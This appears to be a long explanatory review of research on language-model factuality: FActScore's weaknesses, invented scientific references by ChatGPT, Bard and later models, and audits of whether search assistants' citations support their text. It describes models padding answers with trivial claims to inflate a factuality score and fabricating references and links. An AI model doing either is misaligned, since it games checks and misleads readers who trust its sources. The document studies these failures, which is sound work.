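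An overall score can also be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong, if the judge wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects. Min and colleagues measured the verdicts on single claims with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags. A perfect score is 100. The ChatGPT judge got 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies and 80.2 on ChatGPT's, but only 65.8 on Perplexity AI's. If its two kinds of mistake were equally common there, about a third of the claims it flagged were supported, and it missed about a third of the unsupported ones. Its overall score for Perplexity AI was still off by less than one point.

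In 70% of the 30 wrong verdicts examined, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. For example, a judge needs the whole page to establish that an actor wasn't in a film, but it had only five passages. Distracting passages caused another 17% of the errors. The judges also relied on associations that weren't in the passages. Several versions using LLaMA accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Such a judge can make the same mistake for the same reason as the model it is checking.

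### How a bad biography can get a good score

FActScore measures precision but not recall, which is how much of the important information about a person the answer includes. A model could correctly write that someone was born in 1950, stop there, and score 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledged this, left recall to later work, and recommended reporting the number of claims alongside the score.

They later changed their software to penalize very short answers, according to release notes copied by Safety CLI, a software-security service. By default, the penalty applies to answers with fewer than ten claims, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The penalty is similar to the one in BLEU, an older score for machine translation, according to the release notes. If it follows BLEU's formula exactly, the score of a biography with five claims, all correct,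 would drop from 100% to about 37%. The biographies in the study averaged 26 claims or more, so ChatGPT and Perplexity AI weren't raising their scores by giving very short answers.

It does not address padding, which can raise a score because every claim counts equally. In the sentence about Ylona Garcia, the statement that *ASAP* is a television show earned as much credit as the statement that she appeared in it. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case of an answer that gets a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They also trained models to write obvious or repetitive biographies, and these models easily scored over 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

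Their remedy is a filter that runs before the checking. It starts from a list of statements that are true of nearly everyone in a biography, such as that the person exists or breathes. For each claim $c$, a language model estimates the probability $p(c \mid h)$ that the claim is true given a statement $h$ from the list. The weight of the claim is

$$w(c) = \min_{h}\,[-\log p(c \mid h)].$$

A claim that follows from the person's mere existence has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. The filter removes claims that the list already implies, then selects, from the sets in which no claim implies another, the one with the greatest total weight. It reduces ten rewordings of one fact to one claim. This addresses padding but not recall, since an answer with only a few informative claims can still score 100%.

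There is no sign that ChatGPT or Perplexity AI padded their biographies in this way in 2023. The risk is greater for later models, because some researchers had begun to train models to raise their FActScore. A higher score after such training can't by itself show whether a model has become more accurate or just states more obvious facts.

Checking claims one at a time also misses errors in how they fit together. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley. It combined the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of an American football figure of the same name (1970). Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography scores 100% even though it describes no real person.

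Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name, much as a search assistant would. They then changed the scoring rule so that a single person's page had to support all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. Under this rule, the score of a John Hemming biography that combined three men fell from 100% to 71%. Overall, human checkers using the rule gave Llama and Tulu, another open model, scores 8% to 16% lower than under FActScore. ChatGPT handled shared names much better than the open models.

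Citations would not have exposed mix-ups between people with the same name, because each sentence could link to a page that supports it. These mix-ups probably had little effect on the 2023 scores because, according to Jiang and colleagues, Min and colleagues avoided ambiguous names. But users may ask an assistant about someone with a name like John Smith, and retrieval makes mix-ups easier by putting pages about several people with that name into the same prompt.

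## Scientific references invented by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bard

When fact-checkers found nothing in Wikipedia about a claim in a biography, they couldn't tell whether the claim was false. Scientific references are usually easier to check because they give the authors, title, journal and year, and often page numbers and a DOI (a permanent code that leads to the paper online). Anyone with a search engine can use these details to find out whether the paper exists.

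These details are also easy to imitate. A model trained on thousands of papers about shoulder surgery can combine surnames common in the field, a typical title and a suitable journal, even if no real paper has that combination. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) reproduce an example from Bard in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. Four of the five titles in the answer begin "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic", and Bard attributed the papers to the journal *Arthroscopy*. The papers do not exist, but their topic and journal have a likely source. The researchers had based one of their prompts on a review of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in knee and shoulder operations, and *Arthroscopy*, a real journal, had published that review.

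Other invented references include more real details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a survey of papers on computing education, describes one with a real title and the correct venue but the wrong authors. The people listed as authors were all prominent in the field, but they had not published anything together that year.

### Student essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examines 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced in April 2023. Walters and Wilder asked the models for short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, with at least five scholarly sources each. They looked up every reference in library catalogues, Google Scholar and other databases. If a paper seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal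 issue where it should have been.

GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of invented references per essay fell less, from about 2.9 to 1.8. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the articles it cited and GPT-4 invented 18%. Almost all the invented articles were attributed to real journals. Each model invented 70% of the book chapters it cited, but they cited only 33 chapters between them.

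Walters and Wilder counted a reference as real if they found a work that closely matched its title and authors, so citing a real article with the wrong journal was an error of detail. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error, usually in a year, volume or page number. Of all references, about 26% of GPT-3.5's and 62% of GPT-4's were real and had no substantive errors.

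A model that only predicts the next token can still reproduce a much-cited paper's reference, just as it can reproduce a famous person's birth year, because the reference appears in thousands of reference lists in nearly the same words. If this explanation is right, models should invent more references on subjects with less literature, and later tests found that they do. Walters and Wilder argue that one might expect all of ChatGPT's references to be wrong if it only predicted text, so it may recognise some references and copy them exactly, but repetition can explain the correct references without this extra mechanism.

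### Bard and the shoulder trials

Chelli and colleagues set a harder task. They took 11 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies that meet stated criteria. The reviews were from 2020 and about the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder tendons. Chelli and colleagues gave the criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, which ran on PaLM 2 at the time, and asked the models to name the trials that qualified.

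In one study, a reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule, GPT-3.5 invented 55 of its 139 references (40%), GPT-4 invented 34 of 119 (29%) and Bard invented 95 of 104 (91%). GPT-4 found about 14% of the trials in the original reviews used for comparison, GPT-3.5 found about 12%, and Bard found none.

Bard's result may partly come from snowballing, where early errors lead to later ones. Chelli and colleagues describe a "try-and-repeat approach", in which Bard gave several versions of the same nonexistent paper. The 104 references came from only ten lists, so a few early errors could account for many of them. The prompting method may have added to the problem, because the researchers tried each prompt with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the longer answer. They did the same for the GPT models, though, so this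 can't explain the difference between those models and Bard.

PaLM 2 may also have learned fewer references than GPT-4. A small test by another group, described by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), suggests that Bard recalled references unevenly. None of its ten references on hallucinations in schizophrenia was accurate. On a narrower topic, the use of language software to assess suicidal behaviour, all five references led to real papers with matching titles but listed the wrong authors. Google had announced that Bard drew on the web, but neither test shows whether it searched before answering. If it did, the search helped little with the shoulder trials.

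### Newer models without search

The economist Joy Buchanan, in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, expected OpenAI to fix invented citations quickly because the errors are easy to catch. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, by asking it for six literature reviews on mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*). GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 references, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. In total, 56% of the references were invented or contained errors, although the paper's abstract gives "nearly two-thirds".

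GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. ChatGPT's biographies were also worse for obscure people. But the GPT-4o references came from only six answers, and mistakes within one answer are not independent, so the paper's statistical tests make the differences look more certain than they are.

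Most of the invented references had a DOI. Of these 33 DOIs, 21 led to a real but unrelated article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted those references.

For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55% of the 24,518 responses, the title the model gave matched no paper in any of four large indexes. The figure was 35% for the five models released in 2026.

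Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10% of all requests, largely because it declined 52% of them. It invented 21% of the references it gave. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of requests.

When models named a real paper, they often got its authors wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97% and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every checked detail right in only 55% of its responses.

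These rates may be higher because, in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself invented, though it had appeared in print. Some of those sentences may not fit any real paper. A model could still decline to give a reference, but the prompt asked for a complete one.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examines 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 supplied on intensive care for patients with brain injuries and strokes. The table shows its results alongside the others, as percentages of all responses.

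| Test | Models | Invented | Real, with errors | No errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55 | 20 | 26 |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 18 | 20 | 62 |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations* | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | 28 | 27 | 45 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, 2023 to 2026 | 55 | 28 | 15 |

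(Rounding and, in the last row, refusals explain why some rows don't add up to 100.)

The table doesn't show that models got worse after GPT-4, because the researchers checked different details and the tasks differed even more. A model writing an essay on Stonehenge can choose famous works to cite, whereas a model filling a gap in a medical paper needs a specific one.

How often GPT-4o invented references depended heavily on the task. It invented 20% of its references on mental disorders but 78% to 90% in tests for OpenScholar, a system for reviewing scientific literature, according to a 2026 press summary from Nature Asia. The OpenScholar paper, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, gives 78% to 98% for other language models, with the highest rates in biomedicine.

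Akari Asai, who led the work on OpenScholar, later tested GPT-5 for *Nature*. Without internet access, GPT-5 invented or garbled 39% of its references, half as many as GPT-4o, according to an extract in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. The 39% includes real papers with wrong details, so the matching figure in the table is the sum of its two error columns. That sum was 38% for GPT-4 in 2023, on much easier questions.

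### Invented references in published papers

Topaz told CBS News, for *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app had inserted an invented reference into his paper while he was using it to polish the text. The reference got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found 4,046 invented references. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines,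 researchers warn*.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated far higher numbers. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's group had used. Some titles failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of misprints or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers treated only the rise in the unmatched share above its earlier level as hallucinated. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four collections.

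For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's group found in more than three years of papers. Differences in method explain at least some of the gap. Topaz's group flagged individual references and used AI to set aside those with only formatting differences, which probably left out many doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes any increase in unmatched titles after 2022, even from other causes such as more citations of obscure reports. The true number probably lies between the two. Both counts rise steeply from the middle of 2024, and this rise is better established than either total.

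Invented references have also become more common in other fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, with half of these papers coming from the most recent conference. In the sciences and engineering, the share of papers with invented references rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026, according to *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a press release in Business News This Week.

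Researchers disagree about how concentrated the problem is. Zhao and colleagues argue that it isn't limited to a small group of careless authors, because papers with a few unmatched references (at most a tenth of the list) became more common much faster than papers with half or more unmatched. In the science and engineering audit, however, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of the invented references. Both findings can be true if many authors miss one or two invented references while a few authors check nothing.

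Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. When they compared biology preprints with their published versions, 85% of the hallucinated references remained.

These audits can't show which assistant wrote a reference, or whether a language model wrote it. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, also invent references, as the Lancet authors acknowledge in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

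### What changes when the system can search

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise from 2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which would count against the view that search prevents invented references. Their only evidence is the timing, so tests of the systems themselves are more informative.

OpenScholar retrieves text from 45 million open-access papers before it answers, then criticises and revises its draft. When its developers connected the same pipeline to GPT-4o, GPT-4o's correctness improved by 12%, according to *OpenScholar* (2024). Experts preferred GPT-4o's answers to other experts' answers 70% of the time with the pipeline and 31% without it. These figures are for whole answers, so they don't isolate the effect on references.

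In Asai's test, GPT-5 with web access scored 55% for correctness on computer science questions, compared with 54% for human experts and 57% for OpenScholar. This score depends partly on how well citations support the text, so it can't be compared directly with the 39% error rate without web access.

*Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* compares references from five products. SciSpace and Elicit, which search academic papers, had the fewest invented details, and Perplexity was in the middle. ChatGPT 3.5 had the most, and Bing did not differ significantly from it despite having a search engine.

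Even after a search, the model may write the reference itself and alter a name or number, which could explain Bing's result. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database doesn't prevent this. A safer design has ordinary software copy the whole record from the database. Topaz and colleagues recommend something similar, because models that found the right paper often invented its coauthors.

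Chatbots can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems with search. It counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Rates ranged from 3.0% for a version of Claude to 13.3% for Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports don't necessarily contain many invented links. These rates could be too high, because a real page that had gone offline without being archived would also count as hallucinated.

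Most of these errors are easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program that tests whether a link works and looks for it in the archive. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same check but kept proposing links that had already failed.

No such program can establish that the paper behind a working link supports the sentence citing it. The OpenScholar researchers, quoted by Times Higher Education, report that even when other models cited real papers, most of the abstracts did not support the text. Abstracts omit much of what a paper contains, so some of those citations may have been sound. Someone has to compare each sentence with the cited source to find out.

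## Whether the citations in Bing Chat and Perplexity AI support the text

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) collected more than 5,000 answers from four search assistants and paid people to check them against the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

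The four systems were Bing Chat, Perplexity AI, You.com's chatbot YouChat, and NeevaAI, which displayed its answers on an ordinary page of search results. The researchers left out ChatGPT and Bard, which did not put citations in their text in March 2023.

### The questions and the judges

Each system received the same 1,450 questions in late February and March 2023. Of these, 700 were old Google searches, divided into seven groups of 100 by the kind of answer Wikipedia has for them, such as a paragraph, a list or a table. The other 750 were in five groups of 150: essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford; debate topics; how-to searches; and two sets from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

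For one of the Reddit sets, the researchers watched the forum live and sent each new question to the four systems as soon as someone posted it. No search engine had indexed the thread yet, so the systems couldn't copy the replies.

The 34 judges, recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, had to pass a trial round first. They read each answer without its citations and rated its fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5. Next they set aside the sentences that needed no source, such as questions to the user. Nearly all other sentences needed one, including obvious facts such as "The Pope is Catholic". Finally they opened the cited pages and decided whether each gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

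Judging an answer took about four minutes. One person judged most answers, but three people judged each of a random 250. Any two of them, with the cited page open, agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence.

### How partial support counts

Let $S$ be the number of sentences in an answer that need a source, and $S_f$ the number whose own citations, taken together, fully support them. Then

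$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{S_f}{S}.$$

Precision is more complicated, because two pages can each support half a sentence. Let $N$ be the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ is the number that give partial support and also meet two conditions: the sentence's citations together support all of it, and none of them does so alone. Then

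$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}.$$

Suppose a search assistant writes three sentences about the invented lighthouse, this time citing three different pages, A, B and C.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It first shone in 1884 and got an electric lamp in 1926." | A has only the first date, B only the second | Yes | 2 of 2 |
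| "It is 31 metres tall and stands on granite." | A has the height but doesn't mention granite | No | 0 of 1 |
| "It has a single white tower." | A has all of this; C mentions only that the tower is white | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Only page A's citation in the last sentence fully supports its sentence by itself, so $T_{fs}=1$. The two citations in the first sentence make $T_{ps}=2$. Page C's citation doesn't count, because A already supports the whole sentence. Precision is therefore $(1+2)/5 = 60\%$.

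The second sentence gets no credit in either measure, though half of it is supported. Liu and colleagues used whole sentences because they saw no clear definition of a single claim, which makes their recall stricter than if they had scored each claim separately. Recall also treats a sentence with no link the same as one with a wrong link. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, summarised the result as about 50% of statements having "no supportive citations". This overstates the result, since some of those sentences had partial support.

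### What the judges found

The results for each system follow. Recall and precision are percentages.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity AI | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

YouChat lowers the averages, mostly because it left so many sentences without a citation. The other three systems average 65.0% for recall and 78.1% for precision, which more fairly reflects what users of Bing Chat or Perplexity AI would have seen but is still poor. About nine in ten of Bing Chat's links supported their sentences, but four in ten of its sentences lacked full support. Perplexity AI fully supported a larger share of its sentences than Bing Chat did, though a larger share of its links failed to support the sentences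 they were attached to.

Perplexity AI's citation recall is surprisingly high compared with its biographies from the same period, in which only about 36% of the supported sentences had a link. How often it cited sources must have varied a good deal with the question or the version.

NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the questions, whereas each of the other systems declined fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI's scores on the rest are almost the same as Perplexity AI's, although skipping hard questions might have raised them.

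The appendices of *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* break the results down by type of question. The last two columns below are averages over all four systems.

| Type of question | Bing Chat recall | Perplexity AI recall | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essays | 55.6 | 63.0 | 44.3 | 67.8 |
| Debate topics | 57.1 | 64.2 | 47.9 | 70.3 |
| How-to searches | 50.7 | 74.6 | 52.5 | 78.7 |
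| Factual, with the answer spread over a Wikipedia table | 49.2 | 62.4 | 47.1 | 71.1 |
| Factual, with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph | 72.1 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 81.5 |

Citation recall was much lower for essay questions such as "What are the functions of fashion?" than for questions about simple facts, such as the name of Spain's queen. Liu and colleagues suggest that recall depends on whether the search finds relevant pages. If no page answers the question, the model still writes an answer, but no source supports its sentences.

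The table questions fit this explanation. One is a request for Michael Jordan's highest score against every team in the league. The question is purely factual, but the system has to put the answer together from many entries, and recall was about as low as on debate topics. Recall seems to depend on whether a single page states the answer.

### Helpful answers and copied sentences

Across the four systems, citation precision and helpfulness ratings had an almost perfect inverse correlation ($r=-0.96$). Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest helpfulness rating, and YouChat was at the opposite extreme on both measures.

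Liu and colleagues explain this by how much a system copies from web pages. A page almost certainly supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. Their example is an All Souls question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. A search mostly finds pages about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied sentences from those pages with correct links. A system that copies less can write something that sounds more relevant but has less support.

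Search assistants that copied more closely from their sources tended to have higher citation precision, but this pattern depends heavily on Bing Chat. The similarity between the assistants' sentences and the passages that supported them, measured with the machine translation score BLEU, was 44.1 for Bing Chat, 30.0 for NeevaAI, 28.6 for YouChat and 22.3 for Perplexity AI. Similarity and precision had a correlation of 0.80. Perplexity AI copied the least but had the second-highest precision, which copying can't explain.

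The correlation of $-0.96$ is also fragile because it is based on four systems whose ratings all lie between 4.34 and 4.62. Without Bing Chat, it would be about $-0.78$, which can arise by chance with three systems.

It also compares systems rather than individual answers. The averages for the 12 types of question show the opposite pattern. Types with more helpful answers tended to have more accurate citations, with a correlation of about $+0.74$. Simple factual questions scored well on both measures, while essay questions scored badly on both. So the audit gives no reason to think that a helpful answer from a given assistant is more likely to have bad citations.

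How helpful an answer seems is a poor guide to whether its citations support it. The judges rated helpfulness from the text alone, and they rated YouChat's answers the most helpful, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine.

### Medical answers

Later audits have mostly used automatic judges. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a program called SourceCheckup for their paper *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* They took 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, the doctors' reference site UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and the researchers asked five models for a short answer with a list of sources.

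Of the five models, only GPT-4 with its browsing tool, which used Bing, could search the web. The other four, including GPT-4 without the tool, had to produce web addresses from memory, and only 40% to 70% of those addresses worked. The Internet Archive had copies of at most 6.5% of the dead pages sampled for any model, so most of the dead addresses had probably never existed.

Search solved that problem, but about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with search still had no support in any of the sources it listed. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

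Those two figures imply that the unsupported statements are concentrated in some of the answers. GPT-4 split a sample of 72 answers, which a doctor checked, into 330 statements, or about 4.6 per answer. If the answers from the version with search were about as long, and each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only $0.7^{4.6}$, or 19%, of the answers would have been fully supported. Slightly more than half were, probably because nearly all of an answer is supported when the search finds the right pages and none of it is when the search returns the wrong ones.

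GPT-4 also judged whether the sources supported the statements. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can judge medical text reliably. Because GPT-4 was judging its own answers, Wu and colleagues added 100 pairs from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to the check.

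### Deep research reports

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited ordinary search assistants and several deep research tools, using answers from August 2025. Of the 303 questions they asked, 168 were debate questions, often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135.

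For every answer, GPT-5 checked whether each listed source supported each statement and recorded yes or no in a grid. A second grid showed which sources each statement cited. Two measures come from these grids. The unsupported share is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, cited or not. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

For the ordinary search modes of Perplexity, Bing Chat (by then Copilot) and You.com, the unsupported share was between 23% and 47%, and citation accuracy was between 40% and 68%. The results for the longer modes, with GPT-5's ordinary search for comparison, were:

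| Tool | Statements per answer | Relevant (%) | Unsupported, of the relevant (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 34.9 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 31.4 |

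GPT-5's deep research did best by a wide margin, with 12.5% of its statements unsupported. But its reports were so long that this still comes to about 15 unsupported statements per report, and a reader would have to check more than a hundred statements to find them.

Perplexity's 97.5% is hard to believe. The table implies that each report had about seven relevant statements and that almost none of them were supported. But Perplexity gave about 0.2 citations per statement, or six per report, and 58% of those were accurate. For both to be true, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, which were supposed to be mostly introductions and closing remarks. Copilot's figures have the same problem. These are averages, so they needn't fit together exactly, but the mismatch is too large to ignore.

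The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. Three of the eight measures for GPT-5's deep research are exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%, which may be chance or a copying error.

The judge, GPT-5, is a further source of doubt. In a check of 100 pairs, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. If half of those pairs were supported, GPT-5 and the annotators would have agreed on about 81% of them, close to the rate between two people in the 2023 audit. GPT-5 was also judging its own company's tools, and one of them scored highest. The figures are reliable enough to show that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but not to rank tools that are a few points apart.

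### Comparing 2025 with 2023

The three audits use similar words for different quantities.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentence | Statement, split by GPT-4 | Statement, split by GPT-5 |
| Sources that can support it | Those cited in the sentence | Any in the answer | Any in the list |
| Judge | People | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
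| Check on the judge | 82% agreement between people | 88% agreement with doctors | Correlation of 0.62 with people |

Neither of the later audits measured citation recall the way it was measured in 2023. Both count a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, which is an easier test than requiring support from the page linked in the sentence. GPT-4 with search passed this easier test on about 70% of medical statements, so it was not clearly ahead of Perplexity AI, which had a citation recall of 68.7% in 2023. The medical questions were also easier, because GPT-4 had written each one from a web page that contained the answer.

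Citation accuracy in *DeepTRACE* is much closer to citation precision. On debate topics in 2023, precision was 88.8% for Bing Chat, 68.4% for Perplexity AI and 50.0% for YouChat. In 2025, citation accuracy for the three systems ranged from 40% to 68%. At face value, Microsoft's assistant got worse, Perplexity AI at best stayed level, and YouChat could have moved either way. Some of the drop may come from the method, because the 2025 questions were more slanted and the later measure has no rule for a sentence that two pages support only in combination.

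The comparison provides no evidence that these ordinary search assistants, as a group, cited more accurately in 2025 than in 2023. The strong result for GPT-5's deep research suggests that a system can cite much more accurately, if another judge confirms that result. Determining how much has changed would require rerunning the 1,450 questions with human judges.

Columbia Journalism Review reported that when researchers asked eight search tools about news articles, some fabricated links.

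### When the cited page is wrong

Liu and colleagues warn that their audit measured whether citations supported the text, not whether the text was true. A sentence that copied a wrong figure from its cited source, such as a misprinted lighthouse height, would have passed.

*DeepTRACE* found that the deep research tools gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the debate questions. Checking whether citations support the text also misses this problem, because every sentence in a one-sided answer could have a sound citation.

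*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The audits above deal with the first two. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) studied the quality of the sources that chat assistants cite. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local affairs. For each claim they wrote six prompts, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it.

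They then looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, and in lists of fact-checkers, and left out sites with no rating.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources (%) | Non-credible sources (%) | Answers citing a disinformation site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2 | 2.3 | 14 |
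| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 15 |

Very few of the sources were disinformation sites, but GPT-5 cited 20 sources per answer, so 15% of its answers cited at least one such site. The four assistants' answers about Ukraine cited disinformation sites about 130 times, and roughly three-quarters of these citations were to Russian propaganda outlets. These figures measure exposure to such sites rather than errors in the answers, because an assistant may cite a propaganda site to reject its claim.

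The user's attitude made little difference. GPT-4o cited non-credible sources 2.7% of the time for believers and 1.8% for checkers, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, made a much larger difference, raising the share of credible sources from 69.8% to 85.8%. The test was also easier than one using rumours that nobody has debunked yet, because fact-checkers had published articles on every claim, and about 89% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site.

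*SourceBench* (2026) extends this kind of audit to 3,996 sources from 12 systems. It rates them on qualities such as how recent they are and who wrote them, but it doesn't test whether they support the text.

### How readers respond to citations

An unsupported citation does the most harm if readers treat any citation as proof. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered evidence on this through *Search Arena*, a website where users put a question to two anonymous search systems, saw the answers side by side and voted for the better one. Between March and May 2025, they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models.

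The researchers analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. Each system has a strength $s$, and the probability that the answer from system $i$ beats the answer from system $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j + \beta x)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a standardised scale. If $\beta$ is positive, users tend to prefer answers with more of that feature. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209.

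To find out whether users reward good evidence, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. One more standardised unit of supporting citations raised an answer's odds of winning by about 34% ($\beta$ = 0.29), and one more unit of irrelevant citations raised them by about 31% ($\beta$ = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

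Users therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as sound ones. Many of the irrelevant ones were hard to spot at a glance, because the page was on a related topic or the claim differed only slightly from what the page said.

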